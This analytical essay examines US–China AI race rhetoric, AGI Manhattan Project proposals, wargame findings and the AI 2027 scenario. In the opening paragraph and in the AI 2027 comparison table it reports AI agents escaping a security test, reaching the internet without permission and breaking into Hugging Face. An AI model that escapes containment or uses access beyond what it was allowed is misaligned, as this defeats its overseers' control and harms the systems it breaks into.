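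Incidents get officials' attention without requiring them to trust a forecast. In the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without permission, and Stan reports that OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases of troubling behaviour, most of which are not known to have caused harm. Such cases are good evidence that companies have imperfect control of their systems, but little evidence of how quickly those systems are improving. They may therefore persuade a government to share the companies' view of the danger while leaving it doubtful about takeoff.

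Measuring how much AI speeds up research addresses the disagreement directly. But METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other AI developers. Japan had a similar problem in 1904, when it could not prove its military strength to Russia without helping Russia prepare for war. A government could learn what its own companies' evidence shows by requiring them to share it with auditors sworn to secrecy. The government would then have a well-founded view of takeoff, but could not easily prove it to a rival.

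*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. Officials who wait for a precise figure could therefore wait a long time. It would be more practical for them to decide in advance how to respond if several rough measures kept rising together, such as the share of research done without close supervision and the pace of improvement on new tests.

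State control would give the government access to the evidence, but leaders might still not understand it. The Shanghai Innovation Institute is already state-backed, and it described its self-improving system in terms of Beijing's existing industrial goals. Researchers who depend on officials for money have a strong incentive to tell them that the work serves the plan they have already approved.

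A rival would also learn a great deal from a government takeover of the laboratories. If Washington took them over to build superintelligence, Beijing could no longer attribute the American race to the ambitions of a few companies, and its estimate in the example above would rise from 60 per cent to near certainty. A takeover meant to slow the companies down could lower that estimate, but only if Beijing could tell that this was the aim.

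## Whether calls for an AGI Manhattan Project start the race they describe

Some Americans want their government to lead a race to AGI. They often cite China as the reason and propose a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Critics answer that Chinese leaders can read these calls too, and that warning about a Chinese AGI project might help prompt China to start one.

### From an essay to a recommendation

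As early as 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official eventually decided the claim was a sales pitch, according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which takes the story from The New Yorker. At the time, Pan, Beijing's chief adviser on its AI plan, still thought AGI was decades away.

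Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful case in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay from June 2024. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that superintelligence would bring complete military dominance, even over a nuclear power. He compares this advantage to that of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. He writes that billions of automated scientists could open a gap that large within a year or two, and that in a fast takeoff a lead of a few months might be decisive.

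In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had yet to "wake up" to AGI, but that once it did, it could build faster than the United States and steal American algorithms. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States had in total. He therefore wanted Americans to plan for "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He also forecast that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

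Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, asked lawmakers to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation appears in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating that would give the project national priority for supplies. Its definition of AGI started with systems as good as people and ended with systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. The commissioners approved the annual report unanimously, according to Cleveland's *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024).

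The chapter offered no evidence that China had an AGI programme. It described a country that wanted to lead the world in AI and was having mixed success. The United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and model quality, and Alibaba's chairman put Chinese firms at least two years behind. Baidu's chief executive complained that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them. Censors made developers submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models would refuse to answer. The main policy the chapter mentioned, AI+, aimed to spread digital technology through the economy.

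Yet Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Aschenbrenner had predicted a Chinese race, and within six months Helberg was describing it as a fact.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, gave a different justification in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said Americans should assume that China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. This is a reasonable precaution if a late start would be fatal. But it also means that no evidence about China could count against the project, just as the Allies could find no reassurance in German physics papers.

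### What Washington paid for

Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission did not say how the money should be invested. In February 2025, Axios reported that commissioners were still taking the report to lawmakers while Congress was busy with its budget bill. The Commission's leading proposal in its next annual report was a single agency for export controls and sanctions, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

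The White House was not persuaded that AGI was imminent either. Sriram Krishnan, one of its AI advisers, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration kept talking about a race, but with a different goal. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant a world that ran on American technology.

The closest thing to an official AGI Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the mission is a programme for using AI in science, and the order doesn't set AGI as a goal. It tells the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data, and to train models and agents for research. The order provided no money. The department's first round of investments,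 announced that December, came to about $320 million, less than 0.5% of what Microsoft spent on its own infrastructure in 2024.

Military spending on AI was growing before the Commission made its proposal. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's annual request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. A Chinese analyst looking for an American AGI project would have found little in the federal budget and would have had to look at private companies' accounts instead.

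### Who promoted the story

In their April 2026 paper *When the Chips Are Down*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim found that technology companies had used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The Transformer article, by one of the four, is largely based on that paper.

Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind China. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America had to win "the AI War".

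OpenAI's 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Data centres could clearly affect a race to AGI. Copyright has a less direct connection, although a company that expected its Chinese rivals to ignore copyright might sincerely argue that there is one.

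Other companies cited the same race to support opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted tighter controls on chips because China might otherwise build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided" and said that America would win by sharing its technology. Both arguments could be made without knowing much about what Beijing was trying to do.

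Several people who warned about China stood to gain from a response. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Helberg, who is now an under secretary of state, has advised Palantir's chief executive. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis, and by 2026 the fund reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion. These interests don't make the warnings false, and Aschenbrenner may have invested in chips and energy because he believed what he had written.

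In the 2026 chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The missile gap is one example.

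Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for work at RAND and CSET, which the article names as influences on the Biden administration's chip controls. The article discloses this funding and criticises the views that those grants helped to spread, so the connection is more a reason to take its account seriously than to dismiss it.

### How the claim could make itself true

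Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of an actual one. They recognised that the talk reflected some real changes, such as China's new ambition to lead the world in AI. But they thought that it could do harm of its own, and later writers have developed this into an argument with four steps:

1. Influential Americans say that China is racing to AGI.
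2. Washington spends more on AI, restricts China's access to chips, or removes safety rules that might slow American companies.
3. Beijing notices and concludes that AGI is worth more than it had thought, or that Washington means to use it against China.
4. Beijing starts a crash programme, and the original claim becomes true.

The Americans who made the claim would then feel events had proved them right. The believer in the earlier racing example would also be worse off by 30, because it would now have a competitor.

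*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how words alone might produce the second step. It draws on securitisation theory, the study of how people come to see an issue as a threat to survival and then accept measures they would normally reject. If pollution from a power station just across a border killed ten people a year, nobody would expect the neighbouring country to bomb it. If a missile from the same place killed five people, an air strike on the launch site would seem a normal response, although fewer people had died.

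The essay also draws on a 2023 study by Nathan Sears of how great powers handled dangers to humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and damage to the ozone layer. Sears found that they tended to fail when each government treated the danger as a matter of its own national security. *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Aschenbrenner does put American victory first, though word counts alone are weak evidence of that. The essay concludes that a country which sees AGI as essential to its survival will race even without a competitor, as the United States did for part of the Second World War.

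How much calls for an AGI Manhattan Project matter depends on what China would have done without them. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the calls increase American spending, a 60 per cent chance that this spending changes Beijing's mind, and a 60 per cent chance that Beijing then starts a crash programme. The calls then have about a 22 per cent chance of starting a Chinese race. If China would otherwise have had a 10 per cent chance of racing, and the two routes are independent, the calls raise it to about 29 per cent. If China already had a 70 per cent chance, they raise it only to about 76 per cent. People who disagree about whether the calls are dangerous may therefore be disagreeing about how likely China was to race anyway.

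### American statements and Chinese policy

If the argument is right, Chinese policy should have moved towards AGI after the American statements became louder. The main events were:

| Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2024 | Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness* | The leadership's reform resolution proposes an AI security oversight system |
| November 2024 | The Commission recommends an AGI Manhattan Project | China Daily covers the report, mainly as a trade dispute |
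| January–April 2025 | Wang's advertisement; OpenAI's submission | DeepSeek releases R1; Chinese institutions launch an AI safety association; the Politburo studies AI |
| July–August 2025 | The AI Action Plan announces a race for "global dominance" | Premier Li Qiang presents a plan for global AI governance; AI+ sets targets for adoption |
| November 2025–March 2026 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission | The Five-Year Plan calls for exploring paths to AGI |
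| September–November 2026 | Trump says that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" | *Qiushi* warns of an intelligence explosion |

Beijing's public reaction to the Commission was mild. *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, was mostly about a proposal to end China's normal trade status. The only expert it quoted on the AGI project was an American professor, who said that Washington was treating nearly all Chinese technology as a threat. However, China Daily is written in English for foreigners, and an alarmed government might hide its alarm, as Stalin did after Hiroshima.

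China's actions are better evidence. In September 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that there were no signs of a major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-type project, and that most of Beijing's influential advisers did not think AGI was imminent. The AI+ policy of August 2025 did not mention AGI or superintelligence. Transformer reported in 2026 that the government had still made no concerted effort to pool its computing power, which a state-led AGI project on the American model would need. So for more than a year after the Commission's recommendation, Beijing did not visibly respond as the argument predicts.

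Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China is not racing and that American talk could make it race. Each month that China hears the talk and doesn't race supports the first claim but weakens the second. The argument might still be right if the effect is slow, as it was in Moscow, which had detailed reports of the Allied bomb project for almost four years before it mobilised.

Some evidence suggests that talk of a race has weakened Chinese supporters of restraint. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark, reported second-hand, but it suggests that such talk could change the debate inside China well before it changes the budget.

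The Five-Year Plan's reference to AGI is the closest thing in policy to the predicted response. It came 16 months after the Commission's report and four months after the Genesis Mission. But the plan mentions only exploring possible paths, and China's leaders had already called for developing "general" AI in spring 2023, more than a year before Aschenbrenner's essay.

### Other causes

That call came a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The USCC chapter itself says OpenAI's model surprised China's AI industry and showed that America was clearly ahead. A successful product that anyone could try was probably more persuasive in Beijing than an American essay about the future.

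Chip controls are another likely cause. The USCC chapter says the controls and China's own AI ambitions spurred China's chip industry to develop faster. In May 2024, a month before *Situational Awareness*, a state-backed chip fund announced it had raised $47.5 billion. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American restrictions lead to Chinese retaliation and then harsher restrictions.

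The export controls are hard to separate from the public talk of an AGI race because the same beliefs lay behind both. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the analyst Paul Triolo in the Cairo Review, traces how Washington's general worries about AI misuse turned into a worry that China might reach AGI first. If that fear helped to produce the controls, they are part of the second step in the self-fulfilling argument. But Washington imposed them in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release and 20 months before Aschenbrenner's essay. Officials who held these beliefs privately could set off the process without any public campaign.

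The Wire China reports that Beijing responded to strong models from DeepSeek and Zhipu by promoting the use of AI more heavily, rather than by deciding it could win a race to AGI. DeepSeek's success had a clearer effect in the United States, where people who wanted a government race took a private Chinese company's efficient model as support for their case. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was helpful because the administration was considering tighter export controls.

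American race rhetoric isn't needed to explain why *Qiushi*, a Party journal, warned about an intelligence explosion in November 2026. By then, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and China's security minister had warned about American AI models capable of hacking. *Qiushi* also did not call for a crash programme.

This evidence gives little reason to think that calls for a Manhattan Project started a Chinese race to AGI. They may have made Chinese officials more suspicious and agreements harder to reach. The evidence for a larger effect is weak, partly because so much else was happening at the same time.

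### What a better test would need

To test whether calls for an AGI Manhattan Project start a race, researchers would first have to define what counts as China joining one. A single AGI programme with its own budget, a sudden concentration of chips in a few data centres, or new secrecy and travel limits for leading researchers would qualify, but a speech about leading the world in AI would not. Without a definition set in advance, almost any Chinese policy could seem to confirm that the calls had started a race.

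Testing whether these calls start a race would also require separating what Americans said from what they did. The Trump administration provided a partial test in 2025, when it described AI as a race while repealing the diffusion rule and approving some chip sales. During that period, Beijing published its AI+ policy, which emphasized adoption. This is slight evidence against the idea that words alone are enough to start a race, though it is only one policy, and officials would have started work on it earlier.

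The Commission's report recommended that the government play a large part in developing quantum technology as well as AGI. China invests in both, so its work in the two fields could also be compared. If its AGI work grew much faster than its quantum work after November 2024, the call for a Manhattan Project might be one reason. The comparison would have to allow for the much faster progress in AI.

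The best evidence would be records of how Chinese leaders decided, but historians may have to wait a long time for them, as they did for the Soviet papers on Reagan's missile shield. For now, researchers could count how often articles in Chinese policy journals cite *Situational Awareness* or the Commission, and check whether they do so to argue for a larger AGI effort. They could also ask Chinese advisers which American statements their superiors had mentioned, though advisers might exaggerate the effect of American hostility because it is safer to blame Washington.

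### The case for speaking up

Aschenbrenner expects China to compete whatever Americans say. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that Beijing will recognize AGI's importance when AI begins to automate software engineering, when AI companies reach valuations of $10 trillion, and when they build trillion-dollar computing clusters. Most of these developments would come from commercial success, and Beijing would see them even if nobody in Washington mentioned a race. Aschenbrenner also compares China to Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out but was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

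This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks silence would keep China out for good. But his list includes the American build-out, which he wants to speed up, so he accepts much of the self-fulfilling argument and mainly disputes how much the talk matters. He also thinks the difference between a two-month lead and a two-year lead could decide whether America has time to make superintelligence safe. If public warnings alerted Beijing even a year early, they could erase much of the lead he hopes to protect.

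Rendall and colleagues question what the lead would achieve. They point out that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war before America reached superintelligence, and that America could then impose its safety rules on China without unacceptable harm. A rival that had heard the plan in advance might be less likely to hold back from war or accept the rules.

Kuiken and Schriver worry more about the risks of staying silent. Schriver told Axios that he would be more concerned if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead. Large projects take years to prepare. Aschenbrenner thinks the biggest training cluster could need 100 gigawatts of power, and complains that reviews and permits can delay American construction for a decade. If he is right about the timetable, a government that waited for proof that China was racing could not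 catch up by spending more later.

The Commission's proposal also reflects how a democracy funds projects. Only Congress could grant the multiyear contracts the Commission wanted, and its members have to justify such spending to voters. Sacks criticizes the race story but concedes that it works, describing it as an open secret in Washington that attaching the word China to anything will get it done. The original Manhattan Project needed no public campaign, but today's AI companies have to explain their data centres to investors and neighbours.

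However, advocates can argue for the project in public without making claims that the evidence doesn't support. Kuiken's case rests on uncertainty about China, so he could present it to Congress without saying that China is already racing. Lawmakers could then decide how much to spend as a precaution, and cut the project back if better intelligence showed that Beijing was still concentrating on its factories. Beijing would still see the spending, but it would have less reason to think that Washington had already decided to race.

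## Exercises and scenarios with officials and experts

No government has ever had to respond to a rival's intelligence explosion, so researchers have used wargames to simulate the situation. Nuclear strategists did the same because they had no nuclear war between states to study. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes wargames as a structured way of drawing out human judgement when real-world data are scarce. Wargames can show which arguments persuade people who know how governments work, though the results depend heavily on what the organisers tell the players at the start.

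### American players and a Chinese moonshot

The most relevant exercise is Two Moonshots, part of RAND's "Day After AGI" series. According to RAND, players in the series act as the US National Security Council's Principals Committee and recommend a response to the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the exercise.

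In the first turn, players read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. That is about seven times the yearly budget of the Bank of China's real AI programme. In the second turn, a leading American company told them it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, and asked for direct government support. Beijing therefore appeared to believe that AGI was near, and the players had to decide whether Washington should believe it too.

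Participants questioned whether the technical claims behind the Chinese project's 12-month timetable were true, and debated whether being first would give China a lasting advantage. These doubts do not seem to have made them want to wait. They wanted the government to develop the ability to judge such claims quickly, and often recommended helping American companies with investment and looser energy rules. They also considered giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

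How much further the players would go depended on their beliefs. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require cutting short the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

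The players disagreed about two of the quantities in Roussel and colleagues' model, the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control. Two officials could expect AGI within a year and still recommend opposite policies, so a belief in fast takeoff may not be enough to predict what a government will do.

However, the players held these beliefs before the exercise began. An official who has distrusted Beijing for years might both rate the first-mover advantage highly and want an aggressive response, without either opinion causing the other. The exercise shows that the two opinions are correlated, but it doesn't show that a change in belief would change the policy.

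The sample is also small. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run, so the six runs of Two Moonshots probably involved around 80 people. But people in the same room persuade one another, so the six runs may be closer to six observations than to 80. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports 119 participants in ten exercises on a later scenario, about a virus designed with AI.

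### Falling behind in Intelligence Rising

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Rivals are played by separate teams, usually two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and divides its research effort among the branches of a preset "technology tree" that shows which advances lead to which. The facilitator then works out the results of all the moves at once.

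AI races made these simulated worlds less stable. Players repeatedly reached international agreements that then came under strain. Disruption to the chip supply slowed AI progress but did not stop it, and added to the instability. Companies tended to stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally.

In the game, governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes turn to military action to keep the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI", according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). This is the most important pattern for a government that comes late to believing in fast takeoff, and the game's developers have grown more worried about it over time. In the worked example of sabotage, too, a government convinced too late to compete could still attack.

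TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Because the moderator, rather than the players, decided that effect, the game is better evidence of what Western experts might do in Washington's place than of how Beijing would respond.

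The general findings are also less firm than the number of games suggests, because they come from a structured interview with three senior facilitators about almost 200 hours of play. Facilitators may remember dramatic games, such as those with a missile strike, better than quiet ones. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. It also assumes a race to advanced AI, and its technology tree shows players what their research could lead to, which leaves little room for a team that doubts the premise.

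Exercises from 2026 that give the two sides different beliefs about takeoff speed are hard to find. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an exercise in Washington in which members of Congress considered how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a conflict over Taiwan. People who expect a fast takeoff and people who doubt it would both take such crises seriously, so we learn little from these exercises about how either group would treat an AI project that had not yet harmed anyone.

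### The Chinese awakening in AI 2027

The best-known account of a doubting power changing its mind is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Its five writers imagined the next few years by repeatedly asking themselves what would happen next. The scenario is evidence of what they found plausible in April 2025, including how they expected Chinese leaders to act.

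China's leader starts out as a doubter who prefers manufacturing and distrusts software companies. In mid-2026, hawks in the Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he commits fully. He begins to nationalise AI research, makes companies share their discoveries and creates a secure development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The joint project soon has almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to the zone. Some officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan.

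Chinese spies steal the leading American model in February 2027. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but they do little immediate damage because China has already cut the zone off from outside networks. MAIM relies on this kind of sabotage, which here comes after the target has finished its defences.

The scenario assumes that warnings from advisers can fully convince a sceptical leader within months, without an event like Hiroshima, which finally persuaded Stalin. This early change of mind also keeps China in the contest. In one ending summarised by the AI Futures Project, the United States gives China's superintelligence resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. If China's leader had remained sceptical, that superintelligence might not have existed.

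Events up to early December 2026 can be set against the scenario:

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on AI research | Algorithms improve 50 per cent faster in early 2026, then twice as fast, and three times as fast by January 2027 | METR's central figures imply that AI had made overall progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast by October |
| Loss of control | By January 2027, the best model might be able to survive outside its company if it escaped | In July, two OpenAI models escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face |
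| Chinese leadership | Commits fully to AGI in mid-2026 | Xi spoke in July about growth and human control; *Qiushi* warned of an intelligence explosion in November but called for no crash programme |
| Chinese chips | Almost half serve one joint project | The government had made no concerted effort to pool them |
| China's best company | About six months behind | DeepSeek's founder put it 12 to 18 months behind |

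The two speed-ups in the first row measure different things. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms, so doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, and tripling it would make overall progress about twice as fast. METR's central figure for October falls between the two, though its range is wide. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, is also still close to the scenario.

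AI therefore advanced roughly on the scenario's schedule, but the Chinese leadership did not change its mind when it does in the scenario. The difference in computing resources is especially large. In the scenario, China has the equivalent of three million of Nvidia's H100 chips in mid-2026, and its joint project would have had nearly half of them, or almost 1.5 million. DeepSeek reportedly had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips that May. DeepSeek is one company rather than a national project, but a government that had made the scenario's choice would be unlikely to have left its best-known laboratory with so few chips.

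This is modest evidence against the assumption that a rival's beliefs will keep pace with the technology. The conversion may simply be late. *Introducing AI 2027*, a short summary by one of the co-authors, predicts that China will wake up to the technology at around the same time as Washington, in early 2027. Judged by that date, the forecast has not yet failed. Beijing could also be hiding a project, although it would struggle to hide one that took most of the country's new chips.

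The scenario does not seem to have caused much alarm in China. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that some writers took it seriously as a forecast, while others dismissed it as alarmist or treated it as science fiction. Many posts about it had few views or comments, even though people in China could open the website without special software. Officials may still have read the scenario, so these reactions are better evidence about the public than about the leadership.

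### Who plays Beijing and who supplies the takeoff

Nobody plays China in Two Moonshots. The players learn of China's decision to race from an intelligence report, and they cannot find out whether Beijing meant something else by AGI. In games with a Chinese team, the players are mostly Westerners, who may bring an American idea of AGI. The interviews and policy documents discussed earlier suggest that Chinese officials think first of factories and robots, so a team of Westerners would probably join a race more readily than real officials would.

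The organisers also decide that AI will advance quickly, because the exercise needs a crisis to discuss. A player can argue that the rival is wasting its money, but is likely to be proved wrong in the next turn. The exercises, like the famous historical cases, are therefore a poor guide to how often a government would ignore a rival that believes in fast takeoff.

Players also do not bear the consequences of their decisions. Someone who orders a cyberattack in a two-hour game will not face real retaliation, and someone who recommends $200 billion for data centres does not have to find the money. Officials who would face these consequences might be more cautious, or fear might make them more willing to attack. We cannot determine which from the exercises, so the secret sabotage that Abecassis saw in his games may be either more common or less common among real governments.

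### How to test the effect of a belief gap

Organisers could learn more by running one scenario many times and randomly varying only what each team is told about takeoff. Each game would have an American and a Chinese team, and each team would receive a briefing that predicts either a fast takeoff (F) or gradual diffusion (G). Both briefings could be honest, because experts disagree. The fast-takeoff briefing could draw on Chan and colleagues, and the gradual-diffusion briefing on Narayanan and Kapoor. Everything else would stay the same, including what the briefings say about loss of control, because that issue divided the players in Two Moonshots.

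There are four possible pairings, and the test needs all of them. Let FG be the share of games that end in an attack when the Americans expect a fast takeoff and the Chinese do not, and define FF, GF and GG in the same way. The effect of the disagreement itself is

½(FG + GF) − ½(FF + GG)

Suppose attacks occur in 50 per cent of FF games, 40 per cent of FG games, 20 per cent of GF games and 10 per cent of GG games. The formula gives zero for the effect of disagreement, because the mixed pairs and the matched pairs both average 30 per cent. The differences in attack rates would come from the belief in fast takeoff, whether or not the rival shared it. Someone who compared only FG with GG would wrongly conclude that disagreement had quadrupled the risk.

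If disagreement doubled the rate of attacks from 30 to 60 per cent, organisers would need about 84 games for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. With four players on each side, that would take 672 people. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations, so running 84 games is realistic, though finding enough senior officials would be hard. Organisers could also use the games to compare how often teams waited, matched the rival's project or offered an agreement.

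Players should privately write down their forecasts before and after the briefing. Many officials will already have firm opinions, and if the briefing does not change them, the game will not have tested a belief gap. Players should also write down what they think the other side expects. In some games, the facilitator could tell each team what the other was told, which would separate the effect of disagreeing from the effect of misreading a rival. The facilitator should not hint at whether takeoff is coming until both teams have made their final decisions.

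Chinese scholars and former officials should play Beijing in at least some of the games, working in Chinese. Organisers could then compare their choices with those of Westerners playing Beijing from a translation of the same briefing. If the Westerners raced or attacked much more often, that would be a reason to distrust earlier games in which Westerners played China.
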